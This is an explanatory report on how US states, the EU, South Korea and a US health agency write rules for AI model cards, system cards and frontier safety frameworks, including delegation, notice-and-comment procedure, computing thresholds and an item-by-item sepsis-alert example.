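# How agencies write the rules for AI model documentation and safety disclosures

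## Model documents, safety frameworks and how an agency makes a rule

AI model documentation is a developer's written account of what a model is for, how they built and tested it, and where it fails. Developers began publishing this documentation voluntarily in the late 2010s. Legislatures in the United States and the European Union now require some of it, and also require developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for managing severe risks. These statutes often name the document and the topics it must cover in a few lines, then leave an agency, such as a health department, a financial regulator or the European Commission, to decide the detailed contents. In this process, which lawyers call delegated rulemaking, the agency makes binding rules under a power the legislature has given it.

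Legislators delegate partly to save time. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, describes delegation as a way for Congress to attend to "big picture" issues instead of debating every technical detail. Delegation is also practical for AI because the details go out of date within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, drops two of the company's older tests for prompt injection (instructions planted in a web page or file to hijack a model) because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. If a statute had named those tests, regulators would now be collecting useless results.

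### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. At the time, outsiders kept finding systematic errors in models already on sale. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers documented disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such products, where it existed, gave buyers very little information.

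The proposed card has nine sections. The paper includes two worked examples, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What it holds | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, license, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind; uses out of scope | Cartoon effects, descriptions for blind people; not suitable for detecting emotion |
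| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Age and gender tested; skin type relevant but missing from the data |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reason for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail, where the developer can give it | Training portion of CelebA |
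| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Among older men, a much higher share of "smiling" labels were wrong |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, mitigations | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No results by race or skin type |

The results by group are the most valuable part of the card, since a single accuracy figure would have hidden the model's poor results for older men. The other worked card, for a classifier of toxic comments, compares two versions of the same product. Version 1 did badly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated them more evenly. A card therefore describes one version of a model and is out of date once the next is released. California's and New York's laws follow the same logic by requiring a transparency report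 whenever a developer releases or substantially changes a frontier model, which they define as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Mitchell and colleagues let companies keep proprietary training details private, and they acknowledged that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, which is roughly what an agency attempts when it writes a documentation rule.

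General-purpose language models were hard to document in the short format. Such a model has no single intended use, and much of its safety depends on filters, access limits and monitoring outside the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on documentation for whole AI systems, builds on the idea that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a card for the model alone is insufficient. It credits Meta with formalizing that idea. OpenAI had moved in this direction by 2023. In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI acknowledges model cards as an inspiration and explains that the analysis often covers use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

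System cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with chapters on severe-risk evaluations, cyberattack skills, safeguards, agent safety, alignment, model welfare and general capabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a web page with a change log. Nineteen days after publication, the company recorded there that it had corrected its health benchmark scores because of a misconfigured test. Despite their length, system cards still describe a model's purpose, construction, testing and limits, so they count as model cards in the broad sense.

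### What a safety framework adds

A model card describes an existing model. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its most capable models, including models it has yet to build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined the pledge later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

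A typical framework is a series of conditional commitments. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe, such as a novice getting expert help with a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat becomes real. It commits to test its models against the threshold, to add safeguards if a model crosses it, and to hold back release or even development if the safeguards are not ready. Frameworks often lack some of these parts. METR found that all twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, but only nine include capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to test in a way that draws out a model's full abilities.

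OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of this chain. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI judged that Astra met the threshold. Its framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply. Because the framework was written before the test results came in, readers can check OpenAI's decision against it, which they could not do with a model card alone.

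Companies write their own safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, and developers often leave their risk thresholds implicit in how they respond rather than basing them on measurable evidence of harm. The law has begun to make some of these measures mandatory. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework, alongside its older voluntary policy, to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice.

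### The forms a requirement can take

A developer's duty to publish can take several legal forms, which differ in who can change them and what happens to a developer that doesn't follow them. A statute binds directly, and only the legislature can amend it. An agency rule also has the force of law, but the agency can revise it, and a court can strike it down if it goes beyond the statute.

Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law requires. It is not legally binding, so a developer may read the law differently and defend that reading in court. Few companies want to be the test case, so guidance can end up working much like a rule without going through the rulemaking procedure. Whether an agency should have issued a guidance document as a rule is a frequent topic of inquiry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (2012).

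Standards bodies outside government usually write technical standards, and companies often sit on their committees. A standard specifies how to measure or record something, but nobody has to follow it until a law, rule or contract refers to it. Under the EU AI Act, developers can choose to follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. A developer that refuses to sign the code still has those duties and must prove compliance another way.

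A text's legal force has little to do with its precision. METR prints two provisions on capability thresholds side by side, and the voluntary one is much more precise. California's statute requires large developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk, but leaves the form of the thresholds to them. The EU code is voluntary, but it commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers that refer to model capabilities and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

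### Notice and comment in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs rulemaking by federal agencies. It contains a formal procedure, but agencies issue the vast majority of rules through the informal one, called notice and comment (Garvey, 2017). The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* states that an agency must follow the informal procedure to create, amend or repeal a rule.

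Suppose Congress has given an agency the power to prescribe what model cards contain. The agency's staff draft a proposal. If the rule is significant, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House. *Following the Yellow Brick Road* (2018), an outline by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls this office a policy gatekeeper. The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice cites the agency's legal authority and gives the terms or the subject of the rule.

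The agency then accepts comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. A developer might object that one item would expose a trade secret, and a hospital might reply that it cannot buy safely without that item. The agency has to review the comments and answer the significant points. It may change the rule in response, but it must issue a new proposal if nobody could have foreseen the final version from the original one. It publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

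Anyone with a sufficient stake can then sue. The court asks whether the agency had the power to make the rule, whether it followed the procedure, and whether the result is "arbitrary and capricious". To pass the last test, the agency must have looked at the relevant evidence and explained how it led to its choice. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a federal agency's withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seatbelts because the agency, which doubted the belts, had not explained why it gave up on airbags too.

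For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency whose power over AI documents is vaguely worded is therefore in a weaker legal position than it would have been a few years ago. State agencies work under their own states' procedure acts, most of which follow similar steps.

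### Delegated and implementing acts in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes detailed rules through one of two instruments, depending on whether the rules change the law or only apply it.

The Commission can use a delegated act to supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. The duration is usually five years, according to *Use of delegated acts in European legislation* by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards. The Commission consults experts from all the member states before adopting the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national governments, then have two months to review it, and either can stop it from entering into force by objecting.

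An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law and may not supplement or modify it. A committee of national representatives controls the act. If the committee rejects a draft, the Commission can submit a revised version within two months or go to an appeal committee within one month, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*. In urgent cases the Commission may adopt the act first and consult the committee within 14 days, but the act then normally lapses after six months.

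Adding energy use to a list of documentation items in a law's annex would take a delegated act, while prescribing the form on which developers enter the items already listed would take an implementing act. Real cases are harder to classify, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) remarks that the distinction "seems clear only at first sight". The Commission answers for its detailed rules mainly to other political institutions, although the EU's courts can annul them. A US agency, by contrast, has to build a public record of evidence and replies to comments that opponents can later challenge in court.

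### Four conditions for meaningful disclosure

Even after all this procedure, a developer can publish a document that complies with every word of a rule and informs nobody. From here on, disclosure counts as meaningful if it meets four conditions: the content is specific, a reader can compare it across developers, someone can check it, and someone who can act on it uses it. Disclosure that satisfies the legal text but fails at least one condition is nominal. The conditions come from research on disclosure in other fields and are not a legal standard, so a developer can fail all four without breaking the law. Each model-card sentence below was invented to fail one of them.

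The sentence "We tested the model extensively before release and consider its remaining risks acceptable" would fit any model ever released, because it doesn't specify a test, a result or a level of risk. Published documents contain similarly vague statements. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to review by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, although the company has many internal councils. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10 percent for its description of the company's governance structure.

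Precise figures are not always comparable. For example, a developer might report that "The model scored 91 out of 100 on our internal weapons-misuse test." No other developer runs that test, so a buyer cannot tell whether 91 is good. Even scores from the same company may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Shared benchmarks only partly solve the problem. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that, where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of the cases. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to be comparable but also flexible enough for any model, and these two aims are in tension.

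A disclosure can be specific and comparable and still be impossible to check. A developer could report that a version of its model, since deleted, scored 41 percent on the standard public test of biology knowledge at default settings, and nobody could rerun the test. Milder forms of this problem are nearly universal. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results in their collection lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them, and that 98.2 percent of the pairings of model and benchmark had been reported by only one party. Their collection includes leaderboards and company blogs, so the figures describe public reporting in general, not the documents a law requires. An agency that can demand records might also check in private what the public cannot.

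The last condition depends on the reader more than on the text. The sentence "On the public dosing test, the model misread doses given in micrograms in 6 percent of cases" doesn't help if it is on page 287 and the hospital that bought a product built on the model never opens the document. There is little evidence on how much these documents are used. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. This suggests that some users do read them, though a download is weak evidence that anyone weighed a risk. Long documents are less likely to be read in full. The card for Claude Fable 5 came to 319 pages, and even a reviewer who set out to read it reported skipping parts (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The dull pages can still be useful, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra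 and Sol*, observes that many things have to be in a system card in case something goes wrong, even though they look exactly as one would expect. An investigator may read them after an accident.

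## What legislatures fix and what they leave to agencies

Who decides what goes into a required document is the first thing that determines whether it is specific and comparable. A legislature can set the details in the statute, delegate them to an agency, or leave them open for each developer to decide. Recent AI laws mix all three approaches. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording and differ mainly in what they delegate.

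### One threshold in three states

California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's RAISE Act (short for Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same companies. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A developer comes under the law as soon as it starts training a model of that size. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A developer's location makes little difference because the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm alert. Other legislatures may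 follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, points to an emerging consensus on safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The three legislatures wrote both numbers into their statutes. This gives companies certainty, but the computing threshold may become outdated. Only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts cited by Crowell & Moring project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law meant for the most powerful models could then cover many that are well behind the frontier. The threshold can also miss models it should cover. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model with half the computing, that model may fall below the threshold without being any safer.

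The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that triggers based on a model's characteristics may quickly become out of date, and that even a regulator with the power to update them may struggle to do so. It proposed regulating the large companies that build the models instead. The revenue test in the state laws partly follows that approach, but it applies only to companies that have crossed the computing threshold.

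By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that decide which models and developers the act covers and which developers count as large, and recommend any changes. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department should aim for a simple test that lets a company determine before training whether the law will cover it, and lets outsiders verify the answer. The department must also align its proposal with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. It reports its recommendations to the Legislature, and the threshold stays at 10^26 unless lawmakers change it.

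New York and Illinois have weaker versions of this review. Their agencies must include any recommended changes to the law in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029, but they cannot change the threshold themselves. By contrast, a federal executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models contains no computing figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

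### Who decides the content

SB 53 is narrow partly because a broader bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have had a state agency update the coverage threshold by regulation. He then convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contains their recommendations, which SB 53 seeks to put into law. A California State Assembly committee called the new approach "very light-touch" in its analysis of SB 53.

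The act lists the subjects that developers must cover. A transparency report must include seven basic items, among them the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The framework must address ten topics. Developers can put the contents of a transparency report in an existing system card.

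Developers decide how deeply to cover each subject. One company could summarize its risk assessments in a paragraph and another in fifty pages, and no California agency has the power to set a minimum or a common format. This is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". In practice, California has left much of the content to the companies, though the state can penalize a large developer for not following the framework that developer wrote. The Office of Emergency Services runs the channels for reporting safety incidents and for submitting confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The act lets the office make regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules.

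New York started from almost the same list but gave an agency broader power to make rules than California did. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. DIGIT may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information about what happened after an incident and the transmission of safety frameworks to the office, but DIGIT is not limited to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this broad authority with California's law, which has no equivalent.

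DIGIT could therefore probably require every large developer to present its test results under the same headings. New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the topics in a safety framework, while California's must describe how they "approach" them, so DIGIT can define by rule how much detail is enough. The office also decides the form of a disclosure statement that large developers must file and renew at least every two years. The items the act lists are mostly names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so the statement is closer to a company registration than to a model card.

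Illinois gave less power to its agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the agency set up reporting channels, collect fees and prescribe the form of a similar disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. Its operative sections contain no general rulemaking clause. The legislature wrote one formatting rule itself, requiring large developers to publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. This should make it easier to collect summaries from several developers, though a summary can still be vague.

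Illinois also leaves some decisions to auditors. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, following "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". There has been much less time to develop standards for auditing safety frameworks than for auditing balance sheets, so the first auditors will probably have to decide for themselves how detailed a framework must be to comply.

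### Accepting federal rules as equivalent

All three states provide for possible federal regulation of the same developers. In California and New York, the agency may designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The substitute must have reporting requirements substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the agency that it will use the substitute, it satisfies the state's reporting duty by meeting the federal one, and any failure to meet the federal standard violates state law. The agency must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops qualifying.

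If a federal agency's guidance set a ten-day deadline for reporting critical incidents, California could accept it because its own deadline is 15 days, but New York could not easily do so because it requires a report within 72 hours. The guidance would not bind anyone under federal law, but a developer that chose to follow it in place of California's requirement would face a state penalty for failing to comply with it.

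In both states, federal rules can substitute only for the state's incident reporting requirements. A developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports under state law, however demanding the federal rules were. New York also requires developers that use a federal substitute to send copies of their incident reports to DIGIT at the same time.

Illinois lets a federal document replace much more of its law than California and New York do, but on a stricter condition. A developer that follows a designated federal document can satisfy the whole act, including the publication duties, but the document must require independent audits of catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The Illinois agency "shall" designate one or more such documents, whereas the California and New York agencies "may".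 If no federal document requires suitable audits, however, the agency has nothing to designate. The choice of document matters more in Illinois than in the other two states, but the agency makes it by posting on its website, and the act does not require a formal regulation.

### Annexes, codes and decrees

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act's annexes list what the technical documentation and the information for other companies must include, and the AI Office provides a template for the public summary. Many open-source models are exempt from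 the first two duties.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not define an adequate evaluation. Article 56 leaves such questions to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in a process run by the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have imposed common rules through an implementing act. Developers therefore had a reason to cooperate with the drafting, even though signing was voluntary.

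The Commission can use delegated acts to change the computing threshold, amend the lists of documentation items as technology develops, and prescribe how providers measure computing and energy use so that their figures are comparable and verifiable. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, one month longer than usual, and can extend the period by another three. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 can change only through new legislation.

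The Commission cannot settle some questions with a delegated act. The duty to report serious incidents depends on a definition whose scope is uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a registry of code packages. Because the definition is in the body of the Act, the Commission can publish guidance on how it interprets the definition but cannot rewrite it. The Commission has already used guidance to fill another gap. The Act defines a general-purpose model without giving a number, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 gave 10^23 operations as an indication that a model may qualify.

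South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves even its main threshold to the executive. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system trained with more computing than a presidential decree specifies, and must submit the results to the science ministry. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure the American states use, but the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly. The ministry opened the draft decree for 40 days of public comment in November 2025, and the decree took effect with the act.

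### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado regulates a different kind of product, but its law is an example of delegation where the agency is still deciding. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law covers automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data and whose outputs help decide matters such as hiring, lending, housing or health care. Developers must give the businesses that use their software, rather than the public, what is essentially a model card. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, they must disclose the software's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, and provide instructions for appropriate use.

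The attorney general fills in the details by rule. One main question is how much a system must influence a decision before the law applies. The statute refers to outputs that "materially influence" a decision and have more than a trivial effect on it. In August 2026 the attorney general's office offered two definitions of that effect, one with a low threshold and one with a high one. The legislature had left this choice open, and it could determine whether the law covers a hiring tool that only sorts applications.

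The office published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, acknowledged that the office had made constructive changes after earlier comments but argued that several provisions still went beyond the statute. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and when the duties begin. The office had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. He objected that this would not bind the office later and gave businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

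Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. EPIC, a privacy organization, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Because the legislature had left the details to a rule, both sides could argue again over how strict the law should be.

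| Law | Who is covered | Who sets the content | Who can update it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The Legislature lists the topics; developers choose the detail | The Legislature, by passing a new act; yearly recommendations on definitions, the first due by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | The legislature lists the topics; DIGIT can add detail and further duties | DIGIT, by rule, with no set timetable; only the legislature can change the thresholds |
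| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The legislature lists the topics; developers choose the detail and auditors assess compliance | The legislature, by passing a new act; the agency can change the filing form and the accepted federal rules on its website |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The Act and its annexes list the items; the code of practice and AI Office templates add detail | The Commission, by delegated act, with three to six months for objections after adoption |
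| South Korea's AI Basic Act | For the safety duties, systems above a threshold in a decree, now 10^26 operations | The act sets the duties; the government adds detail | The government, by decree; public comment on the first draft lasted 40 days |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and business users of software that influences important decisions about people | The legislature lists the topics; the attorney general adds detail | The attorney general, by rule; less than eight months from the act's passage to the planned start of the first rules |

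### Detail in the statute or in the rule

Companies often prefer detail in the statute because they can plan around it. Governor Kathy Hochul raised a similar concern when she signed the first RAISE text in December 2025, objecting in a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with lawmakers, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 adopted California's definitions and thresholds. They also created the new office, DIGIT, and gave it rulemaking power. The statute is now more precise about which companies it covers, but DIGIT may still have to specify what those companies publish. For now, a developer in New York has less certainty than one in California, because DIGIT can add duties by rule.

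Detail in a statute also has more democratic authority, since elected lawmakers voted for it. It is safer in court too, because opponents can't argue that it exceeds the statute, as the Chamber says Colorado's draft agency text does.

Agencies have a mixed record on speed, although they are supposed to be faster than legislatures because binding law, as the Federation of American Scientists observes, is difficult to change once established. New York's RAISE amendments took 80 days from introduction to signature, according to the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), although the governor and lawmakers had settled their differences beforehand. California voters approved a privacy law in 2020 that required an agency to write rules on automated decisions, and those rules take effect only on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the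 original provision as essentially a placeholder. A legislature that wants to act can evidently outpace an agency, but lawmakers may be busy with something else when California's yearly recommendations reach them.

The argument for leaving rules to agencies because of their expertise depends on which agency writes them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. Large developers must pay the running costs of the department's new office, which should help it hire people who understand AI. SB 53 charges developers no such fee.

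John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws and argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The same reasoning counts against agency rules that name particular tests. A short list of topics lasts longer. California, for instance, requires developers to summarize their risk assessments whichever tests they use, so the requirement still applies when OpenAI retires an old test. But because such a list specifies so little, readers may be unable to compare the resulting reports.

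An agency could make test results easier to compare without choosing the tests, by requiring developers to report the settings they used, the version of the model they tested and any change since the last report. Legislators are unlikely to write or maintain such technical requirements, and New York is the only one of the three states that clearly lets an agency add them.

The computing threshold is the other obvious candidate for delegation, since it may become outdated quickly and a number is easy to amend. But the case for keeping it in the statute is stronger than the case for keeping the details of a report there, because changing the threshold changes who has to obey the law. The EU compromises by letting the Commission propose a new number and elected politicians block it. An American state could achieve a similar result by setting a range in the statute and letting an agency choose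 within it.

New York's broader delegation allows DIGIT to make rules "as needed" but does not require it to. If DIGIT adopts none, developers will decide how much to put in their New York reports, as they do in California.

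## A model card specified item by item: the US health software rule and its repeal

A US health agency has already used the kind of power that New York has given DIGIT. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, published HTI-1, a rule listing 31 items of information that software developers had to supply for each predictive tool in their medical record systems. In October 2026 it published HTI-5, which removes all 31.

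### The certification program behind the rule

ONC runs a voluntary certification program for health software under the HITECH Act of 2009, but it has no general power over AI in medicine. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added conditions that developers must meet to stay certified. Both laws predate model cards. ONC included the model card in one of the program's certification criteria, which are the technical requirements a product must meet to be certified.

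Developers have a strong commercial reason to seek voluntary certification, because hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Certified products support care at more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians, according to *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, a report on HTI-1 in the trade magazine MLO. ONC could therefore reach most of American medicine without a statute on AI, but only through companies that sold certified software. A record-system company had to fill in a card for its sepsis alert, while a startup that sold a nearly identical alert directly to hospitals did not.

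### Which tools needed a card

HTI-1 defined a predictive decision support intervention as technology that supports decisions by using algorithms or models that learn relationships from training data. The output could be a prediction, a classification, a recommendation, an evaluation or an analysis. The definition covered a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month, as well as a language model that suggested diagnoses from a doctor's notes.

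The definition left out software that applies a rule written by people, such as a tool that warns when two drugs interact. HTI-1 called these tools evidence-based interventions and required a shorter list of 13 items for them. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology society, lists the developer, funding source, citation and release date among the items carried over from older rules. The new items recorded whether the tool used data on patients' demographics, social circumstances or health status.

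### The 31 source attributes

ONC called each item on the card a source attribute. It sorted the 31 attributes for predictive tools into nine groups.

| Group | Items | What the developer had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the tool; what value it produces; whether that value is a prediction, a classification or something else |
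| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data included and excluded; use of demographic, social and health-status data as inputs; how representative the data were; how relevant they were to the place of use |
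| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it managed bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the tool was tested on outside data; who tested it; how representative that data was; how the test worked |
| Measures of performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the training source; validity and fairness on outside data; studies of the tool's effect on outcomes |
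| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How and how often the developer monitors validity and fairness; results for each on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance when it finds a problem |

The list goes further than the card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. It includes the tool's funder, the party that ran the outside test and the monitoring schedule. Developers had to write the descriptions in plain language and show them in the software, either on the screen or behind a link.

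ONC specified the headings but let developers choose the measurements under them. One developer could report the share of sepsis cases its alert caught, while another reported a statistic for how well its alert ranked patients by risk. Both would comply, but a hospital could not compare the alerts. ONC had a reason to be flexible, since a tool that predicts kidney failure needs different tests from one that reads clinical notes. But it could still have set measures for a few common uses, such as sepsis alerts.

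### A sepsis alert with useful and empty answers

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treating it cause deaths. The table describes an invented alert that scores every adult inpatient and notifies a nurse when the score passes a threshold.

| Source attribute | Useful answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced | A score from 0 to 100 for the chance of sepsis in the next six hours | A sepsis risk score |
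| Role in the decision | Prompts the nurse to call a doctor; does not order treatment | Supports clinical decisions |
| Cautioned uses | Do not use for children or pregnant patients, whom we left out of the training data | Use with clinical judgment |
| Training data | 310,000 adult admissions at four city teaching hospitals, 2017 to 2022 | A large and diverse dataset |
| Outside test | A university team tested version 3 on 10,000 admissions at two rural hospitals in 2024 | Not available |
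| Validity on outside data | At a threshold of 60, it flagged 2,400 patients and caught 360 of the 600 who developed sepsis | Not available |
| Fairness on outside data | Caught 300 of 480 cases among white patients and 60 of 120 among Black patients | Not available |
| Monitoring | We retest every quarter and notify customers if the share of cases caught falls below 55 percent | We monitor performance regularly |

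A hospital committee can act on the useful answers. The alert caught 60 percent of cases and missed 240 patients. Of the 2,400 patients it flagged, 2,040 did not develop sepsis, so nurses would respond to nearly six false alarms for every correct one. It caught 50 percent of cases among Black patients and 62.5 percent among other patients. The committee might raise the threshold, test the alert on its own patients first or decline to turn it on.

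The vague answers would be true of almost any sepsis alert. HTI-1 required the descriptions to be complete and up to date, so a certification body could have objected to the vaguest of them. But the rule set no minimum level of detail, and the three "not available" entries were lawful.

### What a developer could mark as unavailable

A developer that supplied a tool with its own certified product could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable: the four on external validation, the three on outside performance and effects on outcomes, the two on results from local data, and the two on updates. The developer had to complete the other 20.

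The exemption is practical, because a developer cannot report a test that nobody has run. An honest answer of "not available" is also useful, since a hospital learns from it that the alert has no results from outside the developer's own data. But the optional items included nearly everything a buyer could use to check the developer's figures.

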